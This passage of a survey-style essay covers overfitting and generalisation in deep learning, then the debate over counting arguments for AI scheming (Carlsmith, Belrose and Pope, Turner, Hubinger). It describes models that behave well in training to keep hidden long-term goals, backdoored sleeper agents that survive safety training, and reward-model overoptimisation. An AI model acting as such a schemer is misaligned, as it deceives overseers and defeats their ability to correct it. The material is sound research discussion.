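$$R(f)\le R_{\text{emp}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}},$$

for any loss between 0 and 1. The number of functions that the model can represent does not appear in the formula. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, a function with $P(f)=2^{-500}$ has an error at most 13 percentage points above its training error. For a function that needs a separate bit to memorise each label, with $P(f)=2^{-10{,}000}$, the limit is 59 points, which is useless for a yes-or-no task. The same network can therefore have a guarantee after training on real labels and none after training on random ones.

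But the theorem holds for any preference fixed in advance, including a preference for complicated functions. It is useful only if functions with a high $P(f)$ fit the data. It also doesn't depend on where a network's preference comes from, so Wilson could be right whether the optimiser or the architecture supplies most of it. He does think deep learning differs from other methods in that networks learn their own features, the same few designs work on a wide range of problems, and paths of low loss often connect separately trained solutions.

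### How far sampling can go

Guess-and-check cannot settle the question for networks of practical size. Valle Pérez and colleagues derived a bound that relates the cost of guessing to generalisation. If $P(S)$ is the chance that a single random setting fits all $n$ training examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ of a random fitting setting obeys, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}.$$

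For a convolutional network and 10,000 digits in two classes, they calculated an error bound of 13.4 per cent, while the actual error after SGD was 2.3 per cent. Working backwards from the bound gives a $P(S)$ of roughly $10^{-620}$. The bound is informative because this is far larger than $10^{-3010}$, the probability each labelling would have if all were equally likely. But it also means that guess-and-check would need about $10^{620}$ attempts on a task that is trivial for modern systems.

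On two-class CIFAR-10, the error bounds were 48.5 per cent for the convolutional network and 51.8 per cent for a fully connected one, against actual errors of 32 and 34.1 per cent. With two classes, a bound near 50 per cent guarantees almost nothing. The weights after SGD also had a variance about ten times smaller than the calculation assumed, and using the smaller value pushed every bound above 50 per cent. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this as a possible sign that SGD favours better solutions than random sampling would.

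For larger networks, researchers must rely on infinite-width approximations, local volumes and theorems about simplified models. These approximations are hardest to trust on the effects of width. Mingard and colleagues found that the infinite-width sampler did as well as SGD on digits, but Peleg and Hein found that the benefit of extra width came from SGD. Nobody has tested by direct sampling which of these results holds for networks with billions of weights.

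## 2018–2026: where overfitting persists

Large language models do well on new text partly because they usually train on each passage only once or a few times, which is a simpler reason than the bias of gradient descent or of random weights. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). During the first pass (epoch) through the training text, every batch is new, so memorising one passage does nothing to lower the loss on the next. Overfitting returns when people train on the same text too many times, and some kinds of training never had the protection of fresh data.

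### Repeating the same text

The computing power used for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore repeat some of their data. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much repetition harms performance. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

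They described the falling value of repeats with the formula

$$D'=U+U R^*\big(1-e^{-R/R^*}\big),$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant $R^*$ came out at about 15. With 100 million unique tokens, four passes are then worth about 372 million fresh tokens instead of 400 million, and sixteen passes about 1,050 million instead of 1,600 million. No number of passes is worth more than 1,600 million.

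In this formula the benefit of repetition fades to nothing, but the loss never rises. In practice the loss does rise, which is overfitting by the strict definition. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen midway through some runs, including runs of 44 passes, and expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a standard model reached its lowest validation loss on pass 16 of 100 and got steadily worse afterwards. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) puts this minimum at 9 to 14 passes for a model of fixed size, and earlier for larger models.

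Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for the damage. In its simplest form, their formula for the loss of a model with $N$ weights is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The first three terms stand for the unpredictability of language, the cost of a model that is too small, and the cost of too little training. The last is the overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of weights per unique token. On this account, larger models should make fewer passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, a rule that treated repeated tokens as new chose 700 million weights and ten passes. Lovelace and colleagues' rule chose 2.2 billion weights and three passes. They trained both models, and theirs had a perplexity of 17.73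 against 20.44. (A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely ones.)

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. In their main set of experiments, the extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was close to

$$\Delta L=0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{RN}{U}.$$

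Training a model with 200 million weights for eight passes over 400 million tokens gives $z=3.5$ and adds about 0.078 bits per byte to the loss. With 4 billion unique tokens, the increase falls to about 0.007. Among the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

Earlier advice about model size seemed to conflict because the effect of size depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong kept the unique text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Repeating the text one block at a time, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

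Mixture-of-experts models, a popular design for large systems, are more vulnerable to overfitting on repeated text. They contain many blocks of weights, called experts, but use only a few for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary models that use the same number of weights per token. With 80 million weights active, eight passes over the text did ordinary models little harm, but mixtures began to degrade at four passes and fell behind ordinary models at 32. The damage depended on the total number of weights, including those not used for a given token. The assignment of tokens to experts also settled early in training, so each expert was probably trained repeatedly on the same small share of the text. Dropout and masking (hiding some of the tokens) both helped. With strong masking, mixtures beat ordinary models even after more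 than 64 passes, but no remedy made repeated text as good as new text.

### Much stronger weight decay

Much of the overfitting in these experiments came from regularisation settings inherited from one-pass training. Kim and colleagues restricted their models to 200 million tokens. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of passes for each. They then tuned the weight decay as well:

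| Weights in the model | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best number of passes | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With these settings, every increase in size lowered the validation loss. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, compared with about 3.75 for the best model under the usual settings. The remedy is weight decay, which Hinton and LeCun proposed in 1987, at up to 32 times the usual strength. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting coefficient $P$ by about 70 per cent.

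The best weight decay strength changes with the task, so a value tuned on a small model can be far too low for a large one. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a rule to 104 combinations of model size, data and passes. Under this rule, doubling the number of passes multiplies the best weight decay by about 1.6, doubling the model size multiplies it by 1.3, and doubling the amount of unique text reduces it to just over half.

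Weak regularisation can also distort a comparison between methods. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) made the claim in its title for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the advantage with 257 million weights and 100 million tokens:

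| Model | Loss with weight decay 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the small difference in the last column means little. Most of diffusion's reported advantage came from overfitting in the left-to-right model. Random masking still helped somewhat when added to strong weight decay. Adding a second loss on partly hidden text lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 3.347 to 3.317, and Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

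Another remedy is ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models trained from different random starts. Averaging cancels part of the variance that Geman and colleagues described in 1992. Three of Kim and colleagues' 300-million-weight models together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when their members were trained with more passes and less weight decay than a single model needs, so that each one overfitted somewhat. Kim and colleagues predicted that combining larger models with larger ensembles would lower the loss to a limit of 3.17, which the standard method would need about five times as much text to match. That figure extrapolates from ensembles of at most five models, but the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match even the best ensemble they trained.

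Baron and colleagues found that under an earlier method the loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as they used more computing power. With tuned settings and ensembles, it fell below 3.20 and was still falling. In principle, a developer with plenty of computing power can therefore stop extra training from doing harm. But most of these experiments used under 2 billion unique tokens, and the best settings for commercial models, which train on trillions, may differ.

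### Memorisation in language models

A model can store particular passages and still predict other text well. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model has stored about its particular training set from what it has learned about the source of the text. The researchers estimated total storage by training models on data with nothing general to learn, and found that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, models memorised until they reached this capacity. As the training sets grew further, they memorised less and began to generalise.

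A rough calculation with this figure suggests why training on little text is risky. Kim and colleagues' model with 300 million weights could store about 1.1 billion bits. At a loss near 3.5, each token contains about 5 bits that even a good model cannot predict, so their 200 million tokens contain about 1 billion such bits, and the model has room to memorise nearly all of them. At 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio in one-pass training, the text would contain about 30 billion unpredictable bits, and the model could store less than 4 per cent of them. To lower its loss much on that text, it has to learn patterns that many passages share.

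The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not hold for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on its own transformers, the type of network used in most language models, and got about 0.8. At that rate, the 300-million-weight model could store only about a quarter of its unpredictable bits, which is still enough to cause harmful overfitting over many passes.

Memorizing a few passages from a vast training set takes little of a model's capacity and need not change its other predictions, much as private features did no harm in benign overfitting. But it can still expose private or copyrighted text.

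### Memorisation in image generators

Diffusion image generators learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. A perfect fit to the training data would be useless for making new pictures. Every noisy picture in training comes from an original in the training set, so the function with the lowest possible training loss always leads back to one of those originals.

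In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) identified two times in a diffusion model's training run. At the first, the model starts to produce good pictures, and at the later one, it starts to reproduce its training examples. Stopping between the two gives good new pictures. With very few training pictures, the model memorises them. With enough for the model's size, its architecture prevents memorising. Over a wide range between these extremes, only stopping in time prevents it. A copied photograph looks as good as a new one, so detecting memorisation requires comparing the output with the closest training pictures rather than judging its quality.

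### Fine-tuning on small sets

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Limited capacity doesn't protect against overfitting in this case. A set of 1,000 examples with 500 tokens each carries about 2.5 million unpredictable bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights could store more than 4,000 times as much. Any protection has to come from starting at weights that already predict well and staying close to them.

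Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3 per cent to 30.6 with standard settings, and to 35.8 with smaller batches and repeated passes. Averaging eight such models raised the score to 40.6, slightly above the 39.2 from one standard run on the full 73 billion tokens. Repetition therefore helped, but extra weight decay did not, possibly because it pulls the weights towards zero and so away from the pretrained values that already work.

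Four billion tokens is far more data than fine-tuning usually uses, so this result is weak evidence about making many passes over a few hundred examples. Validation is also harder with so few examples. If a model gets 80 per cent of 50 held-out questions right, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so someone deciding when to stop training could easily mistake random variation for a real change.

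### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust to adversarial examples by finding the most damaging small change to each training image and training on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far $\delta$ can change any pixel. A common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

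In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks overfit badly on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked during training and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They observed double descent in the same models but concluded that it did not explain the overfitting. Early stopping alone matched the gains claimed for nearly all the newer training methods they examined. No other standard remedy, used alone, did significantly better than early stopping.

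*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that adversarial training still overfits on CIFAR-10, mildly when the perturbation limit is 2 and more severely at larger limits. The images and labels are the same at every limit, so neither explains the difference. Plausibly, 50,000 images are enough to learn ordinary classification but too few for the harder task. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation: images generated by a diffusion model, together with guidance from its internal features, consistently improved robustness on three datasets. It also notes that the classifiers competing on RobustBench, a public ranking, still depend on adversarial training, so none of them has avoided the problem by abandoning the method.

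### Reinforcement learning on too few levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training makes the actions that earned rewards more likely. An agent can collect hundreds of millions of observations and still have very little data if they all come from a few situations.

Cobbe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied overfitting with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates at random. They trained agents for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels and measured overfitting as the gap between scores on those levels and scores on unseen levels from the same generator. The gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels, where an agent spends at least 64,000 steps on each level on average, and still noticeable with 16,000. It shows that scores on training levels are a poor guide to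 performance on new ones, though it does not prove overfitting in the strict sense.

The obvious remedy is to generate more levels. One of Cobbe and colleagues' agents met about 2 million of them. Small training sets are still common in experiments: *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on only 20 levels each, to study whether an agent's weights can predict how well it will do on 500 new ones. (More levels of the same kind would not have helped the agent that learned to go right.)

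Developers also want the skills that language models learn through reinforcement learning to carry over to quite different tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents in one domain and tested them in others. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, carried over well even to a simulated science laboratory. Training in domains that required the agent to take in more information and plan further ahead seemed to preserve general ability best, though the paper calls this evidence indicative because it covers few domains. Strictly speaking, poor performance in a new domain is a failure to generalize out of distribution rather than overfitting.

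### Optimising a learned reward

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The score only approximates what people want, and its errors matter more as optimisation continues.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless, but the reward model scores it above any good answer. Choosing the best-scoring of 10 random answers gives a worthless one about 1 per cent of the time, which rises to 63 per cent when choosing from 1,000. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, and measuring its accuracy on random answers would hardly reveal the flaw.

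Measuring this with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score overstated the improvement by more and more. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

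$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d\approx4.5$. By $d\approx12.2$ it has fallen back to zero, and all the benefit of the training has gone.

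Developers commonly add a penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to keep the model close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. It can keep a model from moving too far, but on this evidence stopping training earlier would work as well. Larger language models over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

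Direct alignment methods train the language model on the human comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the same formula fit the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which is easy for a model to exploit, did not help and may have made matters worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) develops a theory of how far a given number of human comparisons allows a model to move before more optimisation does harm, a question that earlier work mostly left aside. Accurate practical formulas are a later goal.

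Over-optimising against a reward model resembles overfitting because more training on the chosen objective eventually makes the answers worse. But testing on new questions from the same source will not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers. Detecting it requires independent judgements of the answers the optimised model now gives.

### Benchmarks that researchers use too often

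Overfitting can also happen in the research process, even when no single model overfits its training data. One way is by choosing the model with the best test score. Suppose 100 models would each solve 80 per cent of all possible problems of some kind, and researchers test them on the same 500 problems. If the results were independent, the best model would score about 84.5 per cent by chance alone, more than four points above its real ability.

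The other way is contamination, where the test problems or their answers get into the training data. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. Developers widely used it to report progress until OpenAI advised them to stop in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some official fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning drew on its knowledge of the project's release notes.

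The benchmark had a second fault, which lowered scores. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The tests often rejected correct fixes that lacked a particular function name or some other unstated detail. That share applies only to a set chosen for its difficulty, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84 per cent, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9 per cent.

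OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, and it has a commercial interest in how people compare these models, although it reported the problem in its own model first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The benchmark can no longer measure how good the three models are, though they may still do well on new programming problems. OpenAI suggests having experts write new problems and keeping them private, which is expensive.

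### What ordinary large-scale training has that these settings lack

When a model trains on text it has never seen, the gradient on each batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the generalisation error. A small enough step that lowers the batch loss therefore also lowers, on average, the loss on all text from that source. From the second pass on, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because the weights already depend on the examples. This bias matters most when the model has many weights for each unique example. More varied data, whether passages, pictures or game levels, reduces it, and noise in the data makes it worse.

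A learned reward, which is a proxy for human judgement, fails for a different reason. Even if every question is new, each training step raises the proxy's score, so its errors can be corrected by better or more recent human judgements but not by more questions.

| Setting | Does test performance fall? | What reveals it | What prevents or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over varied text | Not usually | Loss on each new batch | The supply of new text |
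| Many passes over the same text | Yes, often after 4 to 16 passes | Validation loss | Fewer passes, strong weight decay, dropout, masking, ensembles |
| Language model stores some passages | Not necessarily | Attempts to extract the text | Removing duplicates, more varied text |
| Image generator trained too long | New pictures give way to copies | Comparison with training pictures | Early stopping, more pictures |
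| Fine-tuning on a small set | It can | Held-out examples, if there are enough | Few passes, early stopping |
| Adversarial training | Yes, on attacked images | Attacks on held-out images | Early stopping, extra or generated images |
| Reinforcement learning on few levels | Scores are lower on new levels than on training levels | Unseen levels | Thousands of levels or more |
| Optimising a learned reward | Yes, by the true measure | Independent judgements of the new answers | Stopping early, new comparisons |
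| Reused or leaked benchmark | The score rises without a matching gain in ability | New private problems, probes for memorised answers | Private tests, limited reuse |

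## 2023–2026: the overfitting comparison in the dispute over scheming

A model schemes if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Nobody can rule this out just by watching the model in training, because a schemer would behave well too. Some AI safety researchers have therefore tried to judge how likely scheming is by asking how many goals would lead to it. Since 2024, critics have replied that the same kind of reasoning once wrongly predicted that deep networks would overfit hopelessly.

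### Two counting arguments for scheming

The best-known version comes from *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. Suppose an AI system pursues a goal, knows it is in training, and understands that training will alter it if it scores badly. If its goal is to fill the world with paperclips fifty years from now, it has a reason to earn high reward, because that keeps its goal intact until it has more freedom to act. A system that wanted to cover Mars in glass would have the same reason. Almost any goal can motivate scheming if it extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards the results of the system's actions. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a more specific goal, such as doing what its user asks.

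According to the strict counting argument, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so other things equal we should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith set out this argument but prefers a weaker one, which he calls the hazy counting argument. According to this version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

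He also discusses arguments that depend less on counting and more on the order in which a system changes during training. For example, a system might pick up a long-term goal by accident before it understands that it is in training, and later start scheming to protect that goal.

### The parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published their reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, in February 2024. It contains the parody about overfitting from the first section, which matches the strict argument line by line:

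| | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| The good outcome requires | A fairly specific goal | A fairly specific function |
| The bad outcome allows | Almost any long-term goal | Almost any outputs on new inputs |
| So there are more | Schemers that get high reward | Overfitting networks that fit the data |
| So we should expect SGD to select | A schemer | A network that overfits |

The parody starts from firmer premises than the original, because functions can be counted exactly and nobody has a list of possible goals. In the four-digit addition example, each of the nearly 100 million sums left out of training has 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from those that fit the training data would get only about 5,000 of those sums right. The chance that it gets half of them right is roughly $10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$, yet the trained network generalised.

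The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more of the bad functions. Belrose and Pope answer that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided the starting weights and step size suit the width. The poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues represented bad functions, so no one can defend the parody by supposing that real networks are unable to represent them.

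This case is convincing against the strict argument but weaker against the hazy one. Belrose and Pope also wrote a parody of the hazy argument, in which overfitting deserves substantial weight because a network could overfit in "lots of ways". They consider that conclusion refuted by extensive evidence. But networks do sometimes overfit, as they did on small and noisy data sets in 1990 and still do after too many passes over the same text, so giving overfitting substantial weight in advance would not have been foolish.

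Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise as people want, since otherwise it would have no economic value. A commenter on the post objected that a training procedure's bias has nothing to do with what people want. The commenter argued that when a network generalises badly, its developers work out what the data lacked, collect more varied examples and try again, so some of the good generalisation we see comes from people learning to predict how networks generalise.

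### Starting from a count

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which they reject. The principle gives contradictory answers when people divide up the possibilities differently. If the possibilities are that an event happens or doesn't, every event has a probability of 50 per cent. If the possibilities are all the orientations of a die in space, dice should often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer anything about what SGD is likely to produce from how many networks of each kind there are.

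Carlsmith asked what they would use instead. Suppose one person in a town of 1,000 is a murderer and we have no other evidence. It seems reasonable to give each person about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody chose the murderer at random.

Carlsmith's main example concerns Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give a substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that he also went out the week before. The city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, so the same reasoning favours the cinema, but Bob played golf. Carlsmith doubts that this should much change our view of where Bob ate on Saturday. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had looked,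 and that the failure of this expectation does not by itself make scheming unlikely.

If Bob had sought out Mexican restaurants in another city full of Chinese ones, we should expect him to do so again. Evidence about what SGD selects for could similarly make scheming unlikely. Someone who wants to infer from good generalisation that SGD disfavours scheming therefore has to name a property that SGD selects for and show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but Carlsmith worries that schemers might be simple.

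The restaurant example probably understates how much the counting argument's failure on overfitting should matter. Golf has almost nothing to do with food, but the same training procedure produces both a network's predictions and whatever goals it has. If we went badly wrong by counting in the case of predictions, we have some reason to trust counting less in the case of goals. The example does show that the inference from overfitting to goals needs this link, which the parody alone doesn't supply.

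### Whether there is a goal to pick

The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested avoiding problems with the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI system had a slot containing its goal, and the rest of the system worked out how to achieve that goal, we might treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours as equally likely. The argument for scheming could then hold even though the parody fails.

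Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, and they deny that AI systems are likely to have such a slot. They argue that a system able to pursue any goal would have to learn much that is useless for its actual task, so training tends to produce something more specialised. In their view, a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

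They add that even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and chooses the plan with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, it will probably find one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see no reason to expect it to propose blackmailing the management to prevent lawsuits.

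Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, as when a man buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and knows the ticket will get him there. He argues that if AI systems plan the way strategic people do, they have goals in a strong enough sense for scheming. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if they don't plan this way.

Belrose and Pope also compare training with evolution. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a frog is really aiming at flies or at small black dots, since it would catch the same flies either way. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One commenter on the post replied with the example of human fertility, which has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. People's desires led to plenty of children in the environment where those desires evolved,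 but lead to few in a rich country with contraception. Whatever we call those desires, the difference between wanting children and wanting things that used to produce them now has large effects.

### The estimate of 0.1 per cent

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting the arguments for scheming would not justify so low a figure, because it would only return us to what we believed before hearing them. The figure needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they offer briefly. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning needed for scheming hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees a sign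 that it could get away with something.

Neither point seems strong enough to justify the figure of 0.1 per cent. The evidence for a preference for smooth functions comes mainly from small networks and simplified models, and a language model can already give a very different answer when one word of a question changes.

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger cited experimental evidence against *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* in its comments. For *Sleeper Agents*, he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave in response to a particular cue, then put them through safety training. The deception disappeared in small models but survived in large ones. Hubinger first said that this disproved the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning. He agreed that "disprove" might be too strong after another commenter objected that the researchers had put the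 deception there deliberately. The experiment is evidence about whether deception lasts once it exists, but much weaker evidence about whether it would arise.

### Counting weight settings

Alex Turner, who had himself written two papers built on counting arguments, diagnosed a different mistake. He thinks the strict argument and the parody both fail because they count functions instead of settings of the weights. The experiments with random weights suggest that functions that predict badly can be very numerous and still take up little of weight space.

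This explains why the parody fails without giving up counting altogether. But repairing the argument for scheming then requires saying how much of weight space leads to scheming, and Turner thinks nobody understands future networks well enough to do that. He concluded that counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that language models will start to scheme after pretraining and a little training on human feedback.

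Turner explicitly excluded systems trained to act on their own over long periods, which he considers more dangerous, whereas Carlsmith's estimate is for goal-directed models trained on varied, long tasks. Hubinger also thinks scheming is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text. The three therefore disagree less than they seem to, and Turner's conclusion applies less as developers do more training that rewards models for results on long tasks.

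Hubinger agreed that a count of functions would not work, but said he had never relied on one. Critics pointed to a talk, quoted in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, in which he compared three kinds of well-behaved model to Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. Christ wants exactly what God wants, Luther follows the Bible, and Pascal behaves well for fear of punishment. Hubinger said there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. This is hard to read as a count of weight settings, since a vast number of settings can produce even a single function. Hubinger described the talk as a high-level explanation and gave a more careful version in the thread.

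### Counting programs by length

In that version Hubinger counts programs. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit and feed the result to a general-purpose computer, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit makes a program half as likely. Any bits after the end of the program make no difference.

This way of counting does not predict overfitting. Suppose some training points lie on a straight line, and a program that computes the line takes 50 bits. A program that stores each point separately takes 1,000 bits, plus another 200 to fix arbitrary outputs for new inputs. There are $2^{200}$ ways to choose those last bits, so the memorising programs vastly outnumber the single program for the line. But each of them has a probability of only $2^{-1200}$, and all of them together have a probability of

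$$2^{200}\times2^{-1200}=2^{-1000}.$$

The line has a probability of $2^{-50}$, so it is $2^{950}$ times as likely.

Hubinger then applies the same count to goals. He assumes that a schemer and an aligned model need the same world model and the same procedure for finding plans, so that only their objectives differ. The simplest aligned objective takes $a$ bits. A schemer needs $l$ bits to have a long-term goal at all, and a further $b$ bits to say which one. Any values of the $b$ bits will do, because any long-term goal gives the model a reason to behave well in training. The odds are then

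$$\frac{P(\text{scheming})}{P(\text{aligned})}=\frac{2^{b}\times2^{-(l+b)}}{2^{-a}}=2^{a-l}.$$

Suppose $l=20$, $b=40$ and $a=30$. Any particular schemer's objective takes 60 bits, so the aligned objective is about a billion times as likely as that one. But there are $2^{40}$ such objectives, and together they are 1,024 times as likely as the aligned one. This total does not depend on $b$, so it does not matter how complicated the particular goal is.

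With $l=30$ and $a=20$, the odds are 1,024 to one the other way. The result therefore depends on whether $l$ is smaller than $a$, and nobody has measured either. Hubinger grants that people could contest the assumption that it is, but he thinks even a complete schemer's objective is probably simpler than an aligned one. One reason to doubt this is that both objectives draw on a world model the system already has. If that model includes a good concept of what users want, an aligned objective might need only a short pointer to it.

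Another commenter pointed out that the calculation also leaves out other possibilities, such as a model that pursues something closely tracking reward within each episode. Such a model would be neither strictly aligned nor scheming, and there might be many objectives of this kind. Hubinger accepted the point but defended his version as the simplest one that shows the reasoning is consistent with what we know about generalisation.

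Hubinger expects scheming because networks generalise well, and he would worry much less about a network that tended to memorise. A network biased towards short explanations of a great deal of behaviour might learn one simple strategy that explains nearly all of it, which is to have a long-term goal and do whatever training rewards.

### Belrose's answers

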